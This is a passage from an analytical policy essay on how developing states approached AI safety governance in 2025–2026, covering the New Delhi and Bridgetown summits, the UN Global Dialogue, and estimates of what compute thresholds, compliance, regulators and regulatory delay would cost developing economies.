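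One explanation is that governments weakened the language on safety to keep developing states in the talks. The timing fits, because the texts became weaker as more developing states signed. The Asia Society's *AI for All* pointed out that many Asian countries were also more interested in practical questions, such as how small firms could get computing power without depending more on foreign suppliers. Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's AI programme, told an audience in New Delhi that some people hear talk of safe AI as an attempt to stifle innovation. He assured them that the main aim was to spread the technology.

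But developing states such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria had already signed the stronger texts at Bletchley Park and Seoul, when the subject was catastrophic harm and weapons. They had little reason to object to the cost, because American and Chinese companies would have paid for most of the testing. Dropping the Seoul thresholds saved Kenya almost nothing and mainly benefited the companies that might have had to meet them.

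Some officials from developing states wanted more coordination on safety. At another session in New Delhi, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described a new AI safety network for Southeast Asia and said that states must be able to enforce standards, so that these are not merely "strong on paper". A World Bank vice-president, Sangbu Kim, wanted richer countries and companies to share their methods of protecting AI systems with developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

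The American position changed more visibly than theirs. Washington rejected the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The new text dropped the references to human rights, the United Nations and market concentration, along with the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and relied on "industry-led voluntary measures". This suggests that the drafters were trying to keep American support at least as much as that of Kenya or Indonesia, though the published texts don't show who asked for which change. Britain's position is harder to explain, because it refused to sign in Paris partly over national security, then endorsed a text that addresses the subject no more fully.

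Bot Populi also blames American power and corporate interests for the decline of safety at the summits. It calls for a precautionary approach and a heavier burden on the powerful, so it does not put growth first. However, the essay exaggerates the decline by implying that the first summit's safety commitments were stronger than they were. It quotes an agreement that models "must be proven to be safe before they are deployed", but the Bletchley Declaration contains no such sentence.

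India had its own reasons for wanting a business-friendly summit. Its electronics minister expected more than 200 billion dollars of investment in AI and related technology over two years, and Nolan found that the event often felt like a trade fair. Some policymakers told her that the shift from governance to commerce had begun in Paris. Perhaps the most defensible version of the dilution argument is that the summit's host, a rapidly industrialising state, wanted investment more than rules. That claim applies only to India, though, and not to the dozens of other developing states that endorsed the result.

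The competing explanation is that the summits widened the meaning of safety to include harms that developing states already face. In *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, a South Centre paper, Narayanan and Danish (2026) see the New Delhi summit as showing how developing countries' priorities can enter global AI talks. Researchers made this case more fully at the summit when they launched a network, which the programme called the Global South AI Safety Research Network and the speakers called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI.

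The founders of the Global South AI Safety Research Network include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing states are unlikely to have their own AI safety institutes soon, and that local organisations can find risks that laboratory tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from her own country, Malawi. The local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally into English as throwing away water, so a health chatbot may not recognise that she urgently needs to get to a clinic. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) has the transcript.

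Sibande's example is persuasive because a test for biological weapons would not reveal this fault, and the harm could be fatal. The network plans to address such problems through multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, studies of AI in health care and better evaluation methods. It also wants to advise governments on procurement. A health ministry could insist on a test in Chichewa, one of Malawi's main languages, before paying for a chatbot, and would not need a treaty to do so.

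Yet the New Delhi Declaration supports this explanation less than the network does. It does not mention bias, privacy, disinformation or languages. The Bletchley Declaration, usually remembered for its concern with extreme risks, mentioned the first three, and the ministers at Seoul called for tests that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. The 2026 declaration is therefore narrower on everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. The widening took place in the company commitment on languages and in the researchers' work.

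Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the launch that safety should include bias, misinformation and damage to water and the environment. Rules that apply only to frontier models would leave out many of those harms. Rules broad enough to cover them all would shift much of the cost of compliance to Kenya's own start-ups and ministries.

Thigo, aware of the expense, said that Kenya was the only member from the global South in the international network of AI safety institutes, and that researchers there could not evaluate models without computing power. When the new network launched, Microsoft offered it infrastructure and data. That would help, but the researchers would depend on a company whose AI products they may need to criticise.

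## The United Nations talks of 2026, from Geneva to Bridgetown

The summit hosts chose whom to invite, and a government that disliked the final text could decline to sign it. The United Nations has opened its talks on AI to all 193 members. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two steps by which governments agreed to hold these talks. In 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology that committed them to a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325.

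The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, lead the panel. It assesses the evidence, which governments then discuss in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

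Development is part of the Dialogue's mandate. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's purpose as helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to "closing the digital divides between and within countries". Developing states first had to persuade others at Founex that poverty belonged on the agenda of the environmental talks, whereas they had that point in writing before the first meeting of the AI talks.

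The United Nations talks are discussions, not negotiations. Participants speak, and the two co-chairs write a summary of what they heard. Delegations do not vote on the summary, so it does not oblige any state to act.

*The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (Oweke, 2026) explains why many developing states wanted the talks anyway. Oweke used to negotiate on AI for the Group of 77, the UN bloc of 134 developing states. He writes that many of them feel harmed by international tax and debt arrangements that are now painful to correct, and that they see the UN talks as a way to avoid depending on technology and rules they had no part in making.

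The summaries will feed into consultations between governments and then into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. At that point governments could add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, start work on a legal instrument, or end the UN's work on AI altogether. Getting from a summary to a treaty would take a long time, and a powerful state that opposes a treaty will have many chances to obstruct it.

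### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That figure can't be quite right, because it would leave only 52 with earlier experience, and at least 59 of the 89 states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February must have been in Geneva. He was probably using an older or narrower count.

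Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency about AI's environmental footprint. He said that safety travels with the technology when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, but that without such agreement "a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs". These remarks are from the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session.

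This is a good argument for exporters such as the Bangalore company, but a much weaker one for a start-up in Nairobi that sells only to Kenyans. The start-up doesn't have to meet several countries' differing rules, and if Kenya has no testing rule today, a common standard would be a new expense.

Guterres also discussed how long useful technology takes to reach the poor. Penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and electricity still hasn't reached everyone after a century, while AI could compress decades of development into years. The more one believes this, the more harmful a delay for testing seems. He replied that people trust aviation and medicine because someone held the makers to account. Medicine is an awkward example, though, because drug trials make patients who could have used the drug wait for years. Most people think the wait has drawbacks but is worthwhile.

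Delegates from developing states talked a lot about access. iTnews' *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight* reported the panel's finding that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else, including Europe and Japan. Mohamed al-Menfi, who heads Libya's Presidential Council, complained that Africa has fewer than two per cent of the world's data centres. The article gives Africa's share of world population as 10 per cent, but the actual share is closer to a fifth, so the gap is about twice as wide as the article implies.

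The South Centre, the developing states' think tank in Geneva, told the meeting that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the global South. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the centre asks for money for AI infrastructure, for countries to control how others use their national data to train models, and for governments to mandate technology transfer. The demand for mandatory transfer goes much further than both 2024 General Assembly resolutions, under which transfer was to happen only "on mutually agreed terms", and neither Washington nor Beijing would probably accept it.

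The South Centre asked for "interoperability, not uniformity" in rules, so that countries stay free to try approaches that suit local conditions. It wanted developing states to help write safety standards and to have institutions that can test AI systems and verify the results. It did not ask for an exemption from the standards.

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

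- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
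- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and approaches should be inclusive and interoperable.

The co-chairs do not mention testing frontier models in any of the four areas, although Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems under his first priority. The second area comes closest to what developing states wanted, but the co-chairs do not say who should invest. "Convergence" is the co-chairs' own interpretation of two days of speeches.

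Some participants doubted that their contributions had any effect. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in the technology industry, held discussions in Geneva that week. The groups there agreed that UN-style talks had created places to exchange views, but that it was unclear how those views shape the outcome.

### What 1,500 submissions can show

Before the Geneva talks, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, academics and civil society. The ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

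The difference matters because governments are the ones who would negotiate a standard. Diplomats who bring a safety text to New York with nothing on capacity can now expect a poor reception.

The ITU compares governments with other groups, not poor governments with rich ones, so the finding does not show that developing states care less about safety than rich states do. Roughly seven in ten UN members belong to the Group of 77. If every government had sent one submission, the bloc could have put capacity-building at the top even if every rich government had ranked safety first. We also don't know whether every government sent one. Submissions were voluntary, and a ministry with no staff to spare for AI is unlikely to have written one.

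A ranking is also weak evidence of what a government would refuse. A government that ranks capacity first and safety a close second might accept every test on offer. The categories overlap too. If Malawi trains officials to check a health chatbot in Chichewa, that is both capacity-building and safety, and it is hard to say which one the ministry should choose.

### The speeches of September

World leaders discussed the subject at the General Assembly in September. The week before, Guterres told reporters that a serious international summit on AI made sense "at the right moment", but there was no time to prepare one for the debate, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). In his opening address, he called for "responsible pacing" and a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight, as ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’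 amid AI debate* reported.

Nigeria gave the bluntest reply. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Jahangir and Hendrix interpret this as resistance to putting risk first, which seems right, although Shettima did accept that AI could be used to wage war. In 2023, Tinubu's government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a warning of catastrophic harm. The government may not have changed its mind about the danger, because the declaration included no call to slow AI down, whereas by September 2026 Guterres and several heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

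India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that each nation has a right to its own models and its own "deployment strategies". The second right is harder to reconcile with a safety standard, because a rule that a company must test a model before release is a rule about deployment, and under Jaishankar's wording India would decide for itself whether to have one. He added that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the global South, so he was speaking for India as a future supplier of AI as well as a country that wants to catch up.

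By contrast, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI, which he called long overdue. A convention would bind the states that ratified it. Türkiye is an OECD member and does not belong to the Group of 77, so his speech is weak evidence of what developing states in general want.

Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both warned of an AI divide. Bangladesh asked for affordable access, skills and technology transfer, while the DR Congo backed the UN Dialogue and the proposed capacity fund. South Africa's foreign minister linked the continent's minerals to his demand for an African role in the rules, much as the Congolese prime minister had linked them to AI infrastructure. Bangladesh has no comparable resource, so it has to rely more on the fairness of its case.

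Of the eleven governments in Jahangir and Hendrix's survey, only Nigeria and Argentina came close to saying that safety rules would slow them down. The others mostly wanted access, money or a part in drafting. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping belongs with these because it was about who would control the technology. Speeches to the General Assembly are also written for voters at home, and a leader who attacks paranoia in one may still let his diplomats sign a sensible text on testing.

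### Who signed the call to control frontier models

On 21 September, the day before the debate opened, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its signatories ask for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work on a possible international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

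About one UN member in six had signed the Nordic call, and at least 102 members of the Group of 77 had not. Eighty-nine states had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains no safety standard. But India had a large summit at which to collect endorsements, and the Nordic call had been open for only two months, so the difference doesn't show that the call's more demanding text put governments off.

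Cost is a poor explanation for the missing signatures, because American and Chinese companies would bear most of the expense of testing no matter which states sign. A developing state might hold back because it fears that controls on frontier models will turn into limits on who can get them. It might not want to annoy the US government. Or it might see no benefit to itself in the call, because none of the four requests involves money, chips or training.

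### A framework that is "not a treaty"

On 23 November in Bridgetown, the UN and Barbados hosted the summit that Guterres had called premature in September. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part. The organisers left out military uses of AI and planned no negotiated text.

In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, gave two reasons for choosing Barbados as host. He said that countries exposed to the effects of AI should help shape decisions about it, and that meeting there would broaden a debate that usually centres on the countries with the most advanced systems. He also wanted to broaden the subject of the debate, because risks arise wherever people deploy AI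 without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

The meeting centred on the risk management framework that Guterres had mentioned in New York. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. Three days earlier, Gill had told reporters, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He described the framework as something countries could use to build up their own safety infrastructure.

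Guterres also ruled out a single model for every country. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reports that in his opening speech he spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents, and a stronger ability in each country to test whether AI is safe in local conditions. His position is close to the South Centre's July request for interoperability without uniformity. He may not have taken the idea from the South Centre, since he had already talked about interoperability in New Delhi in February.

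Countries can use the same test for AI models and still set their own rules. Suppose that Brazil and Kenya use the same method to test how well a new model can break into computer systems, and they get the same score. Brazil then bans the model from public offices, while Kenya allows it under licence. Next time, Kenya could rely on Brazil's result and save the cost of the test.

The weakness is that a developer could release its model first wherever the rules are loosest. Guterres warned against a race to the bottom in the same speech, but common terminology won't prevent one. Preventing it would take a minimum standard that applies everywhere, at least to the most dangerous models, and that starts to resemble the uniform rule he had just said he wasn't proposing.

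Gill's assurance that the framework is "not regulation" is also hard to reconcile with independent oversight of advanced models. An inspector who wants to examine an unreleased American model needs either the company's permission or a legal power. The company can withhold permission when inspection matters most, while a legal power would make the framework regulation, though only for a handful of companies. The assurance is believable for Kenya, which would mostly be a user of the framework. I expect it to be less believable for a frontier developer if the oversight is to be effective.

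Reports also differ on the timetable. According to allAfrica, Guterres called on governments to "begin discussions" on the framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he urged them to develop it within a year, and Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* carries a quotation to the same effect from AFP. He may well have said both. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how seriously to take the deadline. Gill named three meetings in 2027 where governments could take the idea further: the second Dialogue in New York in May, a Swiss summit in June, and the G20 in Manchester in December, which falls after the one-year deadline.

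### Safety as a reason to pay for capacity

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that safety and inclusion are inseparable. 谭 reports her as saying that a country without the means to understand and supervise AI systems cannot protect its people.

Speakers who want to reassure developing states usually argue that safety will help growth, as Gill did when he told Goldberg that the framework would build trust "so that diffusion can take place". Mottley instead argued that if safety depends on what a government can check, those who want AI to be safe everywhere have a reason to pay for laboratories and engineers in Bridgetown. This is a better argument to put to Norway than an appeal to generosity.

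Gill cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* in support, saying that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have none. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records in one of these countries, people abroad might well be the first to notice.

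Language is another reason. In a brief published on the eve of the summit, the scientific panel recommended testing AI systems in a country's own languages, because models perform far worse in many of them and can be less safe. Panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria gave African languages and Caribbean creoles as examples. According to the panel, more than 1,000 such languages already have the foundations for better models.

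The United Arab Emirates can act on this alone. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the country's minister, Noura Al Kaabi, presented a model made specifically for the Emirati dialect. Barbados, which has its own creole and fewer than 300,000 people, is unlikely to find the money for a similar project.

The hosts closed the day with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, in which they urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. The Berliner Zeitung noted that it was a political appeal without firm financial commitments and that it was unclear who would formally support it. The newspaper found no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, was pleased that the summit had heeded the Nordic call on frontier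 models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep such models under human control.

### Shared chips and a fund without donors

Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run most AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

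Sharing makes sense for states that need chips only some of the time. Suppose ten countries each need 100 chips for five weeks a year to test models in their own languages. If each bought its own, they would own 1,000 chips that sat idle for most of the year. A single pool of 100 could serve all ten in turn and be in use for 50 weeks. The pool would be too small in an emergency, when a dangerous new model comes out and every country wants to test it in the same week.

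Pooling also does not remove the risk of being denied chips. The United States requires licences for chip sales to many countries, and its officials might worry about every member of a pool, not only the one hosting the machines. So one distrusted member could hold up the purchase for the rest.

The money is supposed to come from a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Guterres had set its target at 3 billion dollars in New Delhi in February, nine months before Bridgetown. In *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, he described the sum as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue and "a small price" for spreading AI in a way that would also benefit the businesses that build it. In Geneva he called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" compared with private investment in AI infrastructure, which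 had approached half a trillion dollars the year before.

At Bridgetown the target was still about 3 billion, now described as initial pledges. The hosts named no donors in their call to action, according to the Berliner Zeitung. Guterres did report that 27 centres in five regions had joined a UN-supported network for building AI skills.

Three billion dollars is a lot for an environmental fund, since the ozone fund took about 22 years to approve that much, but it is small for AI. Divided equally among the Group of 77, it would come to about 22 million dollars per country. If a chip with its share of the server costs 50,000 dollars, which is a rough assumption, the whole fund would buy 60,000 chips and leave nothing for electricity, staff or training. The Biden administration's abandoned export rule would have let a single country such as Indonesia buy nearly that many.

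Guterres's proposal also differs from the ozone fund in its purpose. Donors to the ozone fund promised to meet the agreed extra cost of complying with the treaty, so the amount depended on what the treaty required. Guterres wants to pay for skills, data and computing power, which developing states need whether or not anyone agrees on a safety standard. They may prefer this because the money would come without new duties. But a finance minister in a rich country will ask what the money buys, and there is no standard yet for the recipients to meet.

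### Macron and Mottley on conditions

President Emmanuel Macron of France took a much harder line in a video message to the summit, arguing that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. A meeting he had hosted issued the call, which is separate from the statement of the 2025 Paris summit. He said eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed it.

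Countries can use Gill's framework as they see fit. Under Macron's proposal, AI companies that refused its terms would lose customers in the European Union, a market of about 450 million people that few of them could afford to stay out of.

The effect on developing states would depend on whom the condition covers, which is unclear from Macron's reported remark. If it covered only the companies that build frontier models, Kenya would pay nothing and would probably get better-tested products, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe has little reason to sell an untested version elsewhere. If it covered everyone who sells AI, the Bangalore company would have to accept principles that 18 leaders had signed or lose its European clients. It is already in that position under the EU's AI Act. An Indian government that had just heard Gill say "not regulation" would have some reason to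 wonder whether to believe him or Macron.

Like Macron, Mottley talked about conditions. When asked, she agreed that if an AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, the frontier company behind it should bear the cost, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to shut off a company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica. She thought the right to say "No more" to a supplier had to be a condition of the sale.

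Barbados, the smallest state in the discussion, was as ready as France to attach conditions to trade in AI, but on behalf of the buyer. It has far less power than France to insist on them. The entire Caribbean Community has fewer than 20 million people, and a company that disliked Mottley's terms could stop selling to Barbados and lose very little revenue.

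## What AI safety standards would cost a developing state

Mia Mottley wanted frontier companies to pay for the damage their AI agents do. Preventing that damage also costs money, and at least a rough estimate of how much developing states would pay is possible.

### Who crosses the compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer of such a model has to test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The number of calculations is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts.

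A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used to train a model by multiplying its weights by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. In 2023, a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold. India's Sarvam AI trained a model with 105 billion weights on about 12 trillion tokens. This model would fall below the threshold even if it used every weight for every token, and it uses only about a tenth of them.

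By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations, nearly all of them American or Chinese. If China counts as a developing state, then several developers in developing states exceed the threshold. Judging by published figures, no developer in any other developing state seems to, though many companies keep their figures secret. A start-up in Nairobi that adapts someone else's model is also unlikely to take on these duties by accident, because under the European Commission's guidelines it would normally have to use more than a third of the original training compute.

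India could cross the threshold of 10^25 operations fairly soon. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about 14 million dollars at a rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper on sub-Saharan Africa, mentions a deal to install 12,000 AI chips in five African countries. At that speed, those chips together could reach the threshold in about 24 days.

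By then, the leading companies will have moved far beyond 10^25, so an Indian developer might take on the duties for a model much weaker than theirs. Indira Gandhi's complaint about latecomers would apply again. The European Commission can change the threshold, however. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 and reserves the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which would spare most newcomers.

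### What testing and paperwork cost

For frontier developers, the cost of testing is small next to what they already spend. Schindler and colleagues cite a projection that five American technology companies will invest about 700 billion dollars in AI infrastructure in 2026. If each company employed 200 safety testers at 500,000 dollars a year per tester, a generous guess, the total would be 500 million dollars, or 0.07 per cent of that investment. Kenyan customers might pay a little of this cost through higher prices.

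Rules for ordinary AI systems are a heavier burden. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance for a high-risk system worth 170,000 euros would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. But the study behind these figures estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up and about 71,000 a year to run it. A large software company probably has such a system already, but setting one up could cost a small company more than the product itself.

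These estimates predate the final law and use European wages. The nearest figure for developing states is older and concerns factories. The World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, part of its 2025 World Development Report, gives an average fixed cost of about 425,000 dollars per firm for meeting foreign technical rules. The chapter's summary says "up to" 425,000, which makes the figure a maximum rather than an average.

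The figure of 425,000 dollars appears to come from a 2005 study by Keith Maskus, Tsunehiro Otsuki and John Wilson, who surveyed 159 firms in 16 developing countries. They put the cost at 4.7 per cent of a firm's value added on average. This implies firms with roughly 9 million dollars of value added, so it would be a mistake to present the figure as the likely cost for a start-up in Nairobi.

Certificates themselves can be cheap. According to the World Bank, ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, costs 700 to 5,000 dollars in Ethiopia, including the work to introduce it, and 3,000 to 11,500 dollars in Germany. Firms spend most of the money on changing how they work, training staff and, where there is no local laboratory, sending samples abroad.

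The World Bank also reviews 28 studies of firms that adopted standards. All 12 results on sales were positive, as were four of the six on exports, with the other two not statistically significant. Profits rose in 13 of 16 cases and fell in two. These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern voluntary standards, which firms adopt when they expect to gain. A coffee grower can decide whether a better price makes it worth joining a buyer's programme, but a law would not give growers that choice.

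### What it costs to run a regulator

Writing a rule costs much less than enforcing it. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found some commitment to responsible AI in about 126 of them, but independent oversight bodies in only 28. Where a framework was active, the index found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the global South. Binding rules covered 22 per cent of the policy areas with active frameworks in the South, compared with 58 per cent in the North.

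Two forewords to the index give different reasons. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme emphasises missing infrastructure, money and technical staff. Vilas Dhar, who runs an American foundation, thinks the main shortage is bargaining power, because these states depend on technology they cannot replace. Money for regulators would help a great deal if Opp is right, but if Dhar is right, even a well-staffed regulator in Lusaka might hesitate to fine a supplier that could leave.

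The cost depends on what the regulator has to do. Britain started its own body for testing frontier models with 100 million pounds. In a hypothetical example, Zambia would spend 1.2 million dollars a year to employ twenty engineers at 60,000 dollars each. They could check hospital chatbots and read other countries' test results, but they could not examine a frontier model from scratch.

Staff may be harder to find than money. According to the World Bank, Ethiopia has fewer than 100 auditors for ISO standards, while Germany has 12,000. The overview to the Bank's *World Development Report 2025* warns that strict rules without the means to enforce them invite uneven treatment and corruption. It suggests tiered standards instead, so that small firms start with basic requirements and move up, and calls for neighbouring countries to share laboratories.

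National standards bodies in lower-middle-income countries earn nearly 40 per cent of their income from testing and certification. An agency that sells tests has a reason to require more of them, so a government could recover some of its costs from the start-ups it hopes to encourage.

### What trade studies find about exporters

The World Bank reports that nontariff measures, such as labelling and testing requirements, now affect nearly 90 per cent of world trade, up from 15 per cent in the late 1990s. These figures don't measure how much trade the measures prevent. *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), an interview published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reports that technical measures generally reduce developing countries' exports and that poorer exporters have more products refused at EU and US borders.

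Estimates of the size of the effect vary widely. The best-known estimate concerns aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain. In 2001, Otsuki, Wilson and Mirvat Sewadeh used data on trade between nine African and fifteen European countries from 1989 to 1998 to predict the effect of a strict new EU limit. They expected African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to be 64 per cent, or 670 million dollars, lower than under the international guideline. The limit would prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people. In 2012, Bo Xiong and John Beghin studied actual African groundnut exports and found no significant effect from the limit. Domestic supply problems seemed to matter more.

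Testing itself has a smaller estimated cost. In a 2006 study of 619 firms in 17 developing countries, Maggie Chen, Otsuki and Wilson linked foreign testing procedures to export shares that were about 9 per cent lower. The firms reported their own obstacles, and those that export little may complain more, so the true effect could be smaller.

An international standard may harm exporters less than a regional one. Czubala, Shepherd and Wilson found in 2009 that EU standards for textiles, clothing and shoes reduced African exports, but less so where the EU had followed international standards. This is the best evidence that an international AI standard could help the Bangalore company that sells recruitment software to Europe.

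All these studies concern goods, and AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on exports. Because many of the costs are fixed, they would probably hurt small exporters most. If the Bangalore company sells 5 million euros' worth of software a year in Europe, a quality system at the Commission's estimate would cost 4 to 7 per cent of one year's European sales. A rival with sales of 200,000 euros would probably stop selling in Europe.

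### What a year's delay would cost

The IMF paper is the best starting point for estimating the cost of delay. Schindler and colleagues calculate the productivity gain in each sector by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of firms or workers using it, and the saving on each task. If AI affects 40 per cent of the tasks in a sector, 10 per cent of firms use it, and it saves them 30 per cent on each of those tasks, the sector's productivity rises by 1.2 per cent. They then add up the gains, weighted by sector size, and allow for extra investment, which nearly doubles the effect on output.

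Schindler and colleagues estimate that, under current conditions, AI would raise sub-Saharan Africa's productivity by 0.2 per cent and its output by 0.4 per cent over ten years. (Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), an article by IMF authors, gives 0.2 per cent for output, but that is the paper's figure for productivity.) The much-quoted 4 per cent rise in output comes from a scenario in which more sectors use AI, adoption approaches the level of richer regions and farming benefits strongly. Productivity rises by 2.1 per cent in that scenario. Schindler and colleagues stress that these larger gains depend on governments improving power supply, internet access and skills.

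Suppose the 4 per cent gain arrives evenly over ten years, at 0.4 percentage points a year, and a safety standard delays everything by a year. In the third year, output would be 0.8 per cent above its path without AI instead of 1.2 per cent. The gap stays at about 0.4 per cent for ten years and closes in the eleventh, when the delayed path also reaches 4 per cent. The total loss is about 4 per cent of one year's output. It would be the same if the gain came suddenly halfway through the decade, because a one-year delay always loses one year of the final gain.

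The table compares this with other cases. It assumes that the region's economy is worth 2 trillion dollars a year and ignores its other growth.

| Case | Yearly loss during the climb | Total loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| High adoption; all AI arrives a year late | 0.4% (8 billion dollars) | 4% of one year's output |
| Current conditions; all AI arrives a year late | 0.04% (0.8 billion) | 0.4% |
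| High adoption; a quarter of the gain arrives three months late | 0.025% (0.5 billion) | 0.25% |
| Power, internet and skills do not improve, so high adoption never happens | Grows from 0.36% to 3.6% (7 to 72 billion) | About 20%, and 3.6% a year afterwards |

A standard for frontier models would probably look most like the third case, because people could keep using the previous model while the newest one was being tested. Much of the IMF's larger estimate also comes from farm advice by text message and similar tools, which don't need the newest models. The first case would require a standard so broad, or a regulator so slow, that everything was held up.

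Poor infrastructure is a much larger obstacle than any of these delays. Schindler and colleagues report that 78 per cent of firms in the region have regular power cuts, with average losses of 8.4 per cent of annual sales.

The delay would matter more if AI turned out to be more powerful than the IMF assumes. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments close the same gaps. Fitting a century of 2 per cent annual growth into a decade would require growth of about 22 per cent a year. The World Bank presumably doesn't mean this literally, and its figures on jobs are more modest. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports the Bank's finding that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies.

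Economic output also omits some of the harm that delays would cause patients. Schindler and colleagues cite a Kenyan study of nearly 40,000 clinic visits in which an AI assistant was associated with 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors. If clinics had to wait a year for such a tool, they would make errors it could have prevented, many of which would not appear in the national accounts.

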